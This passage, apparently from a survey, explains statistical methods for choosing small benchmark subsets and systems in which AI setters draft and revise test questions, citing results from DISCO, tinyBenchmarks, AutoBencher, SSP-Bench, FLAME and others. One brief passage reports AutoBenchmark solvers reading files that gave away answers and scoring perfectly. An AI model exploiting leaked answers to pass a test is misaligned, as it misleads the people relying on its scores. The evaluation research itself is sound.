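The simplest rule is Ndzomga's filter, which keeps items with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. It produces a fixed list of items, so anyone can score an agent by counting its correct answers. But pass rates from a small pool of agents are unreliable. If ten agents each have an 85% chance of solving an item, there is an 18% chance that seven or fewer solve it and the filter wrongly keeps it.

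*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) chooses the multiple-choice questions on which past models disagree most. It measures disagreement using the probability that each model gives to each answer option. For each question, it averages these probabilities over the models, calculates the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the average, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual models. The result is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For example, two models might answer a yes-or-no question. If one is certain of "yes" and the other of "no", the average is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is 0, so the divergence is 1 bit. If both models give each answer a probability of 50%, the average is again 50–50, but each model has an entropy of 1 bit, so the divergence is 0. The entropy of the average, like p(1 − p), is the same in both cases.

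They also tried a simpler score, which takes the highest probability that any model gives to each option and averages these. Neither score uses the answer key, so a question that every model fails can rank high if the models choose different wrong answers.

The output is a fixed set of questions and a program that predicts the full score. Rubinstein and colleagues trained this program on the past models' answers to the chosen questions and their known scores on the whole benchmark. They used 382 models to select 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, and ranked about 40 newer models. They measured agreement with the ranking from the whole benchmark using Spearman's rho, which equals 1 when the two orders are identical. Counting correct answers on 100 random questions gave a rho of 0.916. Adding the prediction program, still with random questions, raised it to 0.933, and choosing questions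 by disagreement as well raised it to 0.987.

That result depends on a large pool of past models. Rho was 0.969 with 100 models, 0.844 with 30 and 0.787 with ten. So a builder with 30 past models would have done better by drawing 100 questions at random and counting the correct answers. The method also needs a fixed list of answer options, so it can't be applied directly to open-ended tasks.

An older approach looks for representative items instead of divisive ones. *Anchor Points* (2023) describes each item by a list of the probabilities that past models give to its correct answer, one per model, and treats items with similar lists as close together. It chooses the items that minimise the total distance from every item to its nearest chosen item. To estimate the score on the full benchmark, it weights each chosen item by the number of items in its cluster.

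The matrix of agents A to D shows how this differs from separating agents. If we cluster on right and wrong answers instead of probabilities, the best two cluster centres are q2, which represents four items, and q6, which represents three. Every agent fails q6, so it doesn't separate any of them, but it represents q4 and q7, which most agents also fail. The estimated scores are 4/7 for A, B and C and zero for D. Each estimate is within 1/7 of the agent's score on all seven items, but the two chosen items can't rank the top three agents.

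In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) clustered items by fitted parameters instead of raw results and chose the items at the cluster centres. The parameters came from a version of item response theory that allows several abilities per model. To estimate a new model's score, they combined its results on the chosen items with its predicted chance of solving each of the others. They found that 100 items were enough to estimate a model's MMLU score accurately. In the later comparison by Rubinstein and colleagues, clustering by fitted parameters worked poorly. On ARC, a set of school science questions, choosing 100 items this way gave a rho of 0.708, compared with 0.948 for clustering by raw right and wrong answers and 0.898 for counting correct answers on random items.

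Choosing items by Fisher information returns to the goal of separating agents. The builder fits the two-parameter model to the response matrix, calculates each item's information at each agent's ability, adds it up over the agents, and keeps the items with the highest totals as a fixed set. However, the chosen items may all be informative about the same agents. Suppose the items chosen so far give 4 units of information about a strong agent and 1 unit about a weak one. The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the information, so the two errors are 0.5 and 1. An item that adds 1 unit for the strong agent reduces its error by 0.05, while an item that adds half a unit for the weak agent reduces its error by 0.18. A better rule is therefore to add whichever item most reduces the sum of the errors.

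A fixed set can't suit every agent equally well. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use adaptive testing, which schools have long used for human examinees. They first fit item parameters to the results of past models. Then they test a new model as follows:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of the model's ability.
2. Give it the unused item with the most Fisher information at that ability.
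3. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far. A correct answer leads to harder items and a wrong one to easier items.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

The output is an ability estimate, and each model gets its own selection of items. If every item has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty that matches the model's ability, each adds 1 unit of information, and 25 items bring the standard error down to 0.2. With a discrimination of 1, reaching the same error takes 100 items. Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model, this took about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

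They used 102 models to fit the item parameters and tested the method on training snapshots of six others. They measured accuracy by how far a snapshot's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. With 100 random items and a count of correct answers, the average distance was 16.9 places. Estimating ability from random items reduced it to 10.6, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 8.7, so most of the improvement came from the scoring. Adaptive choice did more to steady the scores, cutting their erratic movement between snapshots to about a third of what random items gave under either scoring method. In the same tests, *Anchor Points* did no better than random selection at 10 or 50 items. Maia Polo and colleagues' 100 items gave a rank distance of 9.8, but the resulting scores fluctuated more than those from random items.

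These experiments followed models as they improved during training. Ranking finished agents of similar ability is a different problem, and there the results conflict.

### Why Fisher information succeeds in one study and fails in another

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, ranging from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.5, on coding, mathematics and specialist knowledge. Each subject had 400 or 600 items. Some had a right answer, and others were open-ended and scored by a separate model. In every subject, the 10% of items with the most Fisher information (40 or 60 items) reproduced the ranking from all the items with a rho of at least 0.95. The top 30% reached 0.99. Choosing items by discrimination alone worked nearly as well, while choosing those closest in difficulty to the middle of the pool was less reliable.

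*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared two ways of selecting items, using 12 models and 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. One used ordinary Fisher information, and the other used a version that averages over the uncertainty in each item's difficulty. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. With 100 items and re-estimated abilities, tau was 0.56 for the ordinary version, 0.80 for the averaged version and about 0.9 for random selection. With 1,000 items, the figures were 0.66, 0.91 and 0.99. When the models were ranked by plain accuracy, the averaged version roughly matched random selection at 400 items, but neither version reliably beat random selection at any size.

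Mandujano Reyes attributes this to how he measured success. The full ranking came from the same fitted model that scored each small set, so almost any reasonable set could reproduce it. This explains why random selection did so well, but not why deliberate selection did so much worse.

The reference ranking in *DualEval* has a similar weakness, because Li and colleagues used the results of the same 18 models to estimate the item parameters, select the items and compute the ranking. In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination, so the most discriminating items already dominate the full ranking. If a tenth of the items have a discrimination of 4 and the rest 0.5, that tenth has 47% of the total weight and up to 88% of the information. A set made of those items is bound to agree fairly well with the full ranking. This agreement shows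 that the ranking depends on a few items, but not that those items would rank other agents correctly.

The number of agents per item is a likelier explanation for the difference. With 12 agents, each item's discrimination is estimated from only 12 answers. If coin tosses decided whether each agent solved each of the 29,309 items, about seven items would still be solved by six agents named in advance and failed by the other six. With 600 items and 18 agents split into two groups of nine, the expected number is 0.002. Keeping a smaller share of the items makes the problem worse. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of their items, whereas 100 items out of 29,309 is the top 0.3%, where discriminations are most likely to be overestimated.

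A set that separates agents well at one ability level may also be nearly useless at another. When Mandujano Reyes calculated each item's information at a single ability, 44% of items had almost none by the ordinary formula at the median ability in his pool, and 88% had almost none at the highest. Li and colleagues instead averaged each item's information over all their models. Random items cover the whole range of abilities, which is often enough when the agents differ widely.

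Rho can also be high when a small set misranks many agents. If the set swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on through all 18 agents, rho would still be 0.98, while tau would be 0.88. A set with a rho of 0.95 can therefore still get the best agent wrong.

Mandujano Reyes also reports that only two of the 66 pairs of models were confidently separated, but that count may be too low. By the formula for independent samples, 29,309 items are enough to detect a gap of about 1.2 percentage points. Random sets of 1,000 items also gave almost the same order as the full set, and the order should have been less stable if the other 64 pairs were indistinguishable. The wide margins of error may come partly from the approximation he used to calculate them.

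### Tests on safety benchmarks

A fairer test ranks agents whose results were not used to select the items. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) did this with six benchmarks that measure, for example, whether models refuse harmful requests. They set aside ten models at random, used the rest to fit the parameters and choose items, and repeated this 70 to 100 times. The table shows the average rho between the ten models' rankings on the small set and on the full benchmark. "Fixed Fisher" is the rule that reduces the sum of the standard errors, and "cluster centres" is a simplified version of *Anchor Points*.

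| Benchmark (items) | Models used to select | Items kept | Adaptive | Fixed Fisher | Cluster centres | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694) | 72 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (1,000) | 67 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench (400) | 67 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety (100) | 67 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| WMDP Bio (1,273) | 19 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
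| SafetyBench (11,435) | 19 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

For every benchmark except SafetyBench, the number of items is the smallest tested at which adaptive testing reached 0.90. This slightly favours adaptive testing, but its lead on three benchmarks is still clear. On AIR-Bench, most of the reduction was possible without any selection method, because the benchmark has far more items than a ranking needs. Using six items instead of 5,694 is a reduction of 99.9%, but 38 random items, a reduction of 99.3%, already gave a rho of 0.93.

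On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive testing never reached that level. Methods based on item response theory did better at very small sizes, reaching about 0.71 with 19 items, compared with 0.46 for random selection. At larger sizes, random items scored by estimated ability also reached 0.97, so the problem there must be the method's choice of items rather than the scoring. SafetyBench had only 19 models for fitting 11,435 items, a shortage like the one in Mandujano Reyes's data.

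Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much discrimination varies between items, since adaptive testing should help most when a few items discriminate much better than the rest. This variation predicted the benefit only moderately well. SimpleSafety had the least variation of the six, yet adaptive testing did much better than random selection on it.

They also point out that estimated ability can spread out models whose raw scores are bunched together. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A wider scale doesn't by itself make the differences more certain. If one model fails five of the 1,000 items and another fails one, they disagree on at most six items, and a five-to-one split is not significant on a sign test.

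### Choosing whole datasets before running any agents

All the methods described so far need results from past agents. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) instead choose whole datasets from a large collection using descriptions of the data, such as size, class balance or statistical features. Their main rule, farthest-first selection, starts with the dataset least like the average, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest chosen neighbour. This produces a varied set of datasets, and they order the models by average rank across it.

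With five of 112 datasets for classifying time series, such as sensor readings, the best selection strategy produced a ranking of 35 methods that had a rank correlation (rho) of 0.95 with the full ranking. Averaged over sets of two to 20 datasets, rho was about 0.95 for farthest-first selection and 0.92 for random selection. For 57 text tasks and 31 models, the averages were 0.96 and 0.93. For 30 datasets on recommending products or films, both averages were about 0.82 to 0.83, and no strategy beat random selection on this measure.

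The descriptions have to reflect what makes models perform differently. In a simulation with ideal descriptions, the average rho was 0.97, compared with 0.90 for random selection. When Gusev and Zaytsev made the descriptions uninformative, the advantage shrank to about 0.01. Five datasets may also be too few for a builder who needs a dependable result, not just a good average. For the typical successful strategy, the lower end of the confidence interval reached 0.90 only with 11 time-series datasets or 12 text tasks. For recommendation, it stayed below 0.90 with up to 20 datasets.

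### Which method suits which situation

With fewer than about 30 past agents, random selection is hard to beat. Filtering items by pass rate is an easy refinement, but how well it carries over to new coding and web agents is a separate question. Fitted discriminations become more useful with 60 or 70 agents, as on most of the safety benchmarks, especially if that is enough agents for the number of items. With 100 or more agents and access to answer probabilities, the disagreement rule of Rubinstein and colleagues has the best results on multiple-choice questions. Without any past results, a deliberate choice can only be based on descriptions of the items or datasets.

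Building a small set can cost more than it saves, because it requires results from many agents on the full benchmark. Suppose a task costs $1 to run and the full benchmark has 500 tasks. Running 30 agents on every task to build the response matrix costs $15,000. A 50-task set then saves $450 on each new agent, so it recovers the initial cost after 34 agents. Published results can remove most of that cost. Without them, a group that wants to compare three agents once should just run those three on the full benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise recommend item response theory for expensive benchmarks that people will use repeatedly, and the full benchmark for one-off comparisons or short tests.

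For a public leaderboard, or for deciding between two strong candidates, a fixed set chosen to reduce the standard errors across the whole pool is usually better than adaptive testing. An adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next item, so fifty one-hour tasks take 50 hours, whereas a fixed set can run in parallel in one hour. It also gives different agents different items, which rules out most of the paired comparison that saves many items when two agents are close. Adaptive testing is more useful when items are expensive and the item parameters are reliable, because it can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

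## Having an AI write and revise the questions

Replacing a saturated benchmark, or testing a skill that no benchmark covers, requires new questions. Having an AI write them costs very little. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) paid half a cent per question in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, with GPT-4o mini as the setter. But questions that a model writes from memory are often so easy that all the strong agents get them right, so most systems test their draft questions on solvers and revise them.

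### The draft-test-revise loop

1. State what would make a good test.
2. Have the setter draft questions or tasks.
3. Run some or all of the solver pool on the draft.
4. Score the draft against the stated objective.
5. Give the setter the results and have it revise or replace the draft.
6. Stop, and keep the best version.

The objective can be a formula or a written description of the skill. A formula lets a program compare hundreds of drafts without human help, but bad questions can score well if its author forgot to rule them out. For example, a formula that rewards only low scores from the agents will favor impossible questions. A written description can exclude impossible questions, but then a person or another model has to judge whether each draft fits it.

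In the second step, the setter can search for good topics or good individual questions. Fifty questions on a topic measure a solver's accuracy with a standard error of at most 7 percentage points, which is enough to tell a hard topic from an easy one. Judging individual questions gives finer control, because even a good topic contains useless questions. But it takes more solvers, because with three, a question's pass rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

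Running the whole pool on every draft measures separation directly but is expensive. With 40 topics of 50 questions each, every draft requires 34,000 answers from a pool of 17 agents, compared with 2,000 from a single agent. A common compromise is to guide the drafting with one or a few cheap models and run the full pool once at the end. The cheap models' answers show which questions are too easy, but not whether the strongest agents will differ on the rest.

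The setter can revise by starting afresh with a list of what was too easy, or by repairing the existing draft. Starting afresh covers more of the subject. Repair makes more sense when the complaint is specific, such as an undefined symbol in an otherwise good question.

Builders usually stop after a fixed number of rounds, which keeps the cost predictable. They could also stop when the score no longer improves, but the score is noisy, and every extra draft is another chance to get a high score by luck. Among 20 equally good drafts, the highest score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high. Testing the top-scoring draft on fresh questions removes this bias.

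### AutoBencher

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) is an early paper that clearly states the loop as an optimisation problem. Its setter was GPT-4 Turbo and its pool was 17 models from 2024 or earlier, so its results come from systems far weaker than today's.

The setter searches over short topic descriptions, such as "Fordism", and writes a set of questions for each. Four quantities determine how good a topic is:

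- Salience is 1 if the topic matters and 0 if it doesn't. For factual subjects, a topic counted as salient if its Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views. For mathematics, the researchers decided by hand.
- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model.
- Separability is the mean absolute deviation of the models' accuracies.
- Novelty measures how badly older tests predict the new ranking. A regression predicts each model's accuracy on the new questions from its accuracies on existing datasets. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies.

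Among the salient topics, the program looks for the one with the highest value of

J = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

The weight of 10 on separability mostly corrects for scale, because the deviations are small numbers. Separability doesn't dominate the total even with this weight. For the economics questions that AutoBencher eventually chose, the three terms are 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, and separability is the smallest, at about a quarter of the total.

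A weakness of novelty as a goal is that a test with random scores would also be hard to predict. To check for this, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues had the setter use different random seeds to write new questions on the same topic. The models' accuracies on these versions correlated at 0.96 to 0.98, so luck in the choice of questions explains little of the result.

AutoBencher searches for hard topics over eight rounds. In each round, the setter proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each salient one, and a cheaper model answers them. The setter then uses the accuracy on every topic so far to propose new topics that should be harder. Novelty and separability affect only the final choice of topic, because calculating them requires the whole pool. After the last round, the program calculates J for every topic, and the setter writes 300 to 500 questions on the topic with the highest J.

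The feedback makes the questions harder. When the setter proposed topics without seeing any accuracies, the best model's error rate fell from 44% to 26% in history and from 48% to 14% in science. A run cost about $15, plus about $45 to evaluate the models.

The table compares human-written questions, before the arrow, with AutoBencher's, after it.

| Subject | Difficulty | Separability | Novelty |
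|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.10 → 0.44 | 0.031 → 0.042 | 0.05 → 0.39 |
| Economics | 0.06 → 0.32 | 0.011 → 0.026 | 0.13 → 0.43 |
| Science | 0.40 → 0.48 | 0.020 → 0.031 | 0.22 → 0.39 |
| Several languages | 0.61 → 0.11 | 0.043 → 0.047 | 0.24 → 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0.39 → 0.51 | 0.178 → 0.122 | 0.24 → 0.84 |

In the figures reported by Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, the multilingual questions were much easier than the human-written ones, and the mathematics questions separated the models less. This contradicts their statement that the improvements hold in all subjects. In the other subjects, separability rose by at most 0.015, while the standard deviation of the measure is 0.016 even with several hundred questions.

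The paper's accuracy figures for each of the 17 models in three subjects give another reason to doubt those gains. The mean absolute deviation of these accuracies is 0.06 in history, 0.07 in economics and 0.09 in science on AutoBencher's questions, and 0.15, 0.15 and 0.13 on MMLU's. By this calculation, the human-written questions separate the models better in all three subjects, although the figures in the table may cover fewer models. In economics, accuracies ranged from 27% to 88% on MMLU but only from 26% to 67% on AutoBencher's questions. These harder questions lowered the strong models' accuracy, but the weakest models' accuracy was already too low to fall much.

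AutoBencher was much better at finding surprising results. Gemini Pro, which ranked sixth on the human-written economics questions, fell almost to the bottom on Fordism. When crowd workers wrote questions on the chosen topics, the results were again more novel than on the existing benchmarks. But the best model's error rate on the crowd workers' questions was roughly 40% to 60% lower than on the setter's. This means that much of the difficulty of the setter's questions came from how the setter wrote them rather than from the topics.

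Li, Kaiyom and colleagues say that people still have to check AI-written questions before anyone relies on them, and that such benchmarks should complement human-written ones.

### Information that only the setter has

A setter that works from memory gets some answers wrong, and it can't reliably write questions that are too hard for itself. AutoBencher therefore gives the setter information that the solvers don't get. For factual questions, this is a Wikipedia article. For mathematics, the setter writes a Python program along with each question, and the program's output becomes the answer. For questions in other languages, the setter writes in English and passes the question to a translation system, which fails for languages that the system translates badly.

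When the researchers took away the Wikipedia articles in economics, the questions barely separated the models. Two models answered every question correctly, the median accuracy was 95%, and separability fell from 0.026 to 0.004. With the extra information, human reviewers found about 5% of the answers wrong across the subjects, from 3% in mathematics to 7% in history.

The information makes the answer more reliable, but the question can still be unclear. One science item asks what the ratio of two carbon isotopes in buried organic matter is "below normal", and the expected answer is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". The setter had the article, but a solver without it can hardly tell what the question means.

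This method also depends on what the solvers are allowed to use. AutoBencher's solvers had no web access and had to do the mathematics without running code. An agent with a browser can open the same Wikipedia article as the setter, and an agent with Python can write the same program. A setter that writes questions for such agents needs a different advantage. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues suggest giving it more computing time, or using tasks that are easier in one direction than in the other. For example, a setter can browse the web and pick a fact it finds, and the solver then has to find that fact from a description.

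### Choosing single items by weighted sum

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) applies the loop to safety, security and privacy. It tests whether models refuse harmful requests, comply with harmless ones that sound dangerous, make up facts, and leak personal data. The setter drafts questions in rounds for every test except the one on personal data.

Each question starts from an outside source, such as a Wikipedia article or a database of real AI incidents, and has to pass checks on its subject, answer and quality. Three small models from different companies then attempt it. If their average score is above a target range, the setter is told to make the next questions harder, and if it is below, easier. The privacy items come from templates. A program inserts invented personal details into legal and medical documents, so the details a model should not reveal are known exactly.

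A second panel, with models of many sizes from the same three companies, then answers every question in the accumulated draft. SSP-Bench uses the results to calculate each question's difficulty, p, the share of models that fail it, and its separability, p(1 − p). Two more terms compare the wording of questions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Diversity is the smallest distance between any two chosen questions, and novelty is the average distance from a chosen question to the nearest one in an older benchmark. The program repeatedly adds the question that most increases the weighted sum of these four terms, skipping any that is too similar to one already chosen. Separability has the highest weight, 5.0.

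Part of that weight again corrects for scale, since p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25 while difficulty can reach 1. But it also has an effect that is easy to miss. If the weight on difficulty is 1 and the weight on separability is w, these two terms give an item a score of

(1 − p) + w p(1 − p)

With w = 5, the score is highest when 40% of the panel solves the item. With w = 1, which weights separability and difficulty equally, the score simplifies to 1 − p² and is highest when p is 0. Equal weights therefore favour items that nobody solves, which don't separate the agents and may be broken. The highest-scoring item has a pass rate above zero only if separability has more weight than difficulty.

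Deniz and colleagues compared several ways of choosing items from the same draft and tested each set on models that had played no part in the choice. They scored each set from 0 to 1 by combining how well the models' rankings agreed between independent runs of the whole process with the share of model pairs that differed by more than one percentage point. The results were as follows.

| Items chosen by | Safety | Made-up facts |
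|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.896 | 0.835 |
| Difficulty alone | 0.947 | 0.861 |
| Equal weights | 0.927 | 0.863 |
| Published weights | 0.954 | 0.863 |

Random sets varied by about 0.01, so deliberate selection clearly helped. The advantage of the published weights over difficulty alone is too small to mean much. This may be because models answered most of the factual questions correctly. When a question gets more right answers than wrong ones, making it harder also increases its separability, so the two measures pick many of the same questions. They would no longer do so for a draft full of very hard questions.

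Models' scores on the finished safety test spanned 48 points, compared with 14 on the older benchmark. On the safety test, 94% of the pairs of models differed by more than one point, but a gap that small could be due to chance. With about 1,770 prompts, a score of 70% has a standard error of 1.1 points. The share of pairs that differed by more than three points was still 83% for safety, but only 62% for made-up facts.

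The new safety ranking was uncorrelated with the old one (Kendall's tau of −0.02). The old benchmark had averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their output contains harmful language, and the two kinds of test favoured different models. Removing the two language tests raised tau to 0.67. Better items would not have fixed the old ranking, because the problem was that it combined two different things into one score.

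Drafting the questions with small, cheap models seems to have little effect on the final rankings. When Deniz and colleagues repeated the process with three much stronger models in place of the three small ones, the final safety rankings had a tau of 0.93 with the originals. They note that they tried only one alternative panel, and that absolute scores, though not the rankings, depend on which model judges the answers.

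### How the weights change the test

Suppose a setter has drafted eight mathematics questions, ten agents have answered them, and the final test has room for four.

| Item | Topic | Share of agents that solve it | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | Algebra | 40% | 0.24 |
| 3 | Algebra | 30% | 0.21 |
| 4 | Algebra | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5 | Geometry | 80% | 0.16 |
| 6 | Geometry | 90% | 0.09 |
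| 7 | Probability | 90% | 0.09 |
| 8 | Statistics | 20% | 0.16 |

The objective is the number of topics in the test plus a weight times the sum of p(1 − p), so the best four items depend on the weight.

| Weight on separability | Items kept | Total p(1 − p) | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 | 1, 2, 5, 8 | 0.81 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, 5, 7, 8 | 0.66 | 4 |

Suppose one agent solves only the four algebra items, and another solves item 1 and everything outside algebra. The first wins by 4 to 1 with the highest weight, and the second wins by 4 to 1 with the lowest. Both tests separate the agents clearly but rank them in opposite orders. The choice of weight is therefore partly a decision about what the test measures, and results from the pool can't settle it.

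Real agents can be just as uneven. In SSP-Bench's privacy test, GPT-5 mini leaked no personal data when the prompt looked like a database query, but leaked it 93% of the time when asked to paraphrase a document. The model's overall privacy score therefore depends heavily on how many prompts of each type the test contains.

Wider coverage comes with weaker separation, though. Item 7 separates only nine of the 45 pairs of agents, while item 1 separates 25. The first set is better for comparing agents on algebra, and the second or third is safer for a general mathematics test.

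A setter that writes questions can often avoid this trade-off by drafting a harder probability question, while one that only selects items has to work with item 7 as it is.

### Covering the subject first

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME, a system that starts with the topics a test should cover and writes multiple-choice questions on them from textbooks. A subject expert chooses the books and checks a list of topics based on their chapters, which takes a few hours. FLAME then writes questions for every chapter, so no part of the subject is dropped just because the agents do equally well on it.

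FLAME's setter, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first summarises the chapter's concepts and how they depend on one another, then writes a chain of reasoning steps, and finally writes a question whose solution follows those steps. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, checks each step against the chapter. Checking a written solution is easier than solving the problem from scratch, so writing the steps first makes the answer key more reliable. If Claude finds a fault, Gemini receives a description of it and tries to fix it, without any input from solvers. FLAME discards questions that still fail after a fixed number of attempts.

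In early trials, nearly all the easy and medium questions were simple and barely distinguished between models. Islam and colleagues therefore kept only hard questions that require the solver to apply, analyse, evaluate or create something.

The researchers produced 1,854 questions from 84 chapters for $515, or 28 cents each. Experts then checked the answer key by solving samples of the questions independently. Among randomly chosen questions, the key was wrong for 3 of 100 in machine learning, 0 of 80 in corporate finance and 0 of 22 in personal finance. Among questions that at least one of the two strongest models had missed, where errors should be more common, it was wrong for 2 of 88. The researchers consider this better than the published error rates of 5% to 6.5% for well-known human-written tests. The machine learning sample is too small to be sure of that difference, and finding no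 errors in 22 questions is compatible with a true rate above 10%. The checking took 118 hours, which at $50 an hour would have cost more than ten times as much as writing all the questions.

Islam and colleagues measured coverage as the entropy of the distribution of questions over topics, divided by its maximum. A value of 1 means every topic has the same number of questions. They measured difficulty and separability in the same way as *AutoBencher*, using 12 models.

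| Subject | Test (questions) | Coverage | Difficulty | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | FLAME (970) | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.108 |
| Machine learning | MMLU-Pro (85) | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| Machine learning | Humanity's Last Exam (21) | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.056 |
| Corporate finance | FLAME (685) | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.091 |
| Corporate finance | FinanceMath (106) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.077 |
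| Personal finance | FLAME (199) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| Personal finance | FinanceMath (94) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.077 |

FLAME covered all three subjects more evenly than the existing tests and separated the models best in two of them. In personal finance, FinanceMath separated them better with half as many questions. Humanity's Last Exam was by far the hardest of the machine learning tests and separated the models least, although 21 questions are too few to conclude much.

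Covering topics evenly also lets each one be scored separately. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did well in most areas of machine learning but came last among the open models in online and sequential learning, a weakness that an overall score would not show.

Covering every chapter makes the test long. Four questions might be enough to tell apart 12 agents that each answer a given question the same way every time, and 11 might be enough to rank them, but a test with one question per chapter needs at least 84 across these three subjects. Scoring each chapter separately takes many more. If the agents are expensive to run, the builder has to use broader topics.

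Islam and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions miss some kinds of reasoning, that the books' biases carry over into the test, and that experts still have to check the answers. They add that a model that does well on the test must also be checked in the field where people will use it.

### Writing down what to measure before designing tasks

Textbooks supply a list of topics, but they don't cover skills such as spotting a doomed research idea. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoBenchmark, a framework in which a research agent builds entire benchmarks for other research agents. A research agent is an AI system that can search the web, write code and work for hours.

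The agent first has to write down what the benchmark should measure and why that is useful. It then compares at least three substantially different ways of measuring it, saves its sources, and builds ten tasks with grading criteria and a reference solution for each. The solvers don't start until the reference solutions score at least 0.9 under the real grading procedure. This rules out some impossible tasks, but not those whose reference solution and grading share a mistake.

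After the solvers have run, a language model checks whether the benchmark measures what its description says, is correct, has feasible tasks, is useful, and is acceptable overall. The agent then revises the version with the lowest solver score among those that passed this review. Each run has ten rounds.

This review found faults that the scores couldn't show. In one draft, the solvers could read files that gave away the answers, so they got perfect scores, just as they would on an easy test. In another, the agent cited a book chapter but had saved only a university's home page. A third version scored 47, the lowest of its run so far, but failed on feasibility. The agent went back to an earlier version and eventually reached 44 with all five criteria met.

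Li, Jin and colleagues also varied how much direction a person gave at the start. The table shows the average scores on the final versions of one of their benchmarks, in which the task is to judge whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism of a research paper. The first row is for a different benchmark, because the agent chose its own subject in the run without direction. The agent got no feedback from Nemotron or Claude Opus 5 during the revisions.

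| Direction from a person | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98 |
| One sentence | 84 | 84 | 81 | 83 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | 44 | 51 | 39 | 66 |

Detailed direction made the benchmark much harder, including for held-out models. The gap between the best and worst model was 18 points with no direction, 3 with one sentence of direction and 27 with detailed direction. The one-sentence version therefore separated the models far less than the undirected one, even though it was harder on average. AutoBenchmark selects for low scores, so nothing in its loop prevents the gap from shrinking. The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only ten tasks, with one attempt at each.

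Human direction also helped later in a run. In a benchmark about repairing faulty training code, Muse Spark still scored above 92 after five rounds. The researchers then continued the run with two copies of the agent, one working alone and one with instructions from a person. The person told it to make the jobs last several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by how the code behaved. Muse Spark scored 64 on the best version from the instructed copy, compared with 88 for the copy that continued alone.

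Muse Spark 1.1 set the questions, served as one of the solvers, graded the answers and reviewed the benchmark, so a blind spot in that model could go unnoticed at every stage. Li, Jin and colleagues expect agents to need less direction as they improve, but say that nobody yet knows how to delegate the choice of which problems are worth making difficult.

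## Having the agents set questions for each other

Most systems that draft and revise questions have a single setter, whose blind spots can affect the whole test. In a contest, every agent writes questions for the others and answers theirs, so the questions come from many setters. A stronger agent that joins may also write harder questions.

In 1535, as Xu and colleagues recount, Antonio Maria Fior challenged his fellow mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia to a duel in which each man set thirty problems for the other. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. A duel between AI agents needs rules for when each agent scores and for how to decide whether an answer is right. These rules determine what kind of question benefits the agent that writes it.

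### Answers that a program can check

In SKATE, each question is about what a piece of code outputs. A program gets the correct answer by running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, so the setter doesn't supply it. The setter writes nine wrong answers, and solvers see three of them alongside the correct one.

A game has 50 rounds. In each round, every agent gets three tries to write a question that runs without error, has nine different wrong answers and isn't too similar to its own earlier questions. All the agents then answer all the questions, including their own. Models' answers can change with the choice and order of the options, so Gould and colleagues repeat each question with new options until the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy is below 5 percentage points. By the usual formula, that takes 100 answers from an agent with 50% accuracy and 36 from one with 90%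 accuracy.

SKATE then compares the agents in pairs on each question. The agent with the higher accuracy wins, but a difference of less than 5 points is a draw. These results go into TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. Writing a good question helps an agent's rating only indirectly, because an agent that writes about its own strengths will face some questions that suit it.

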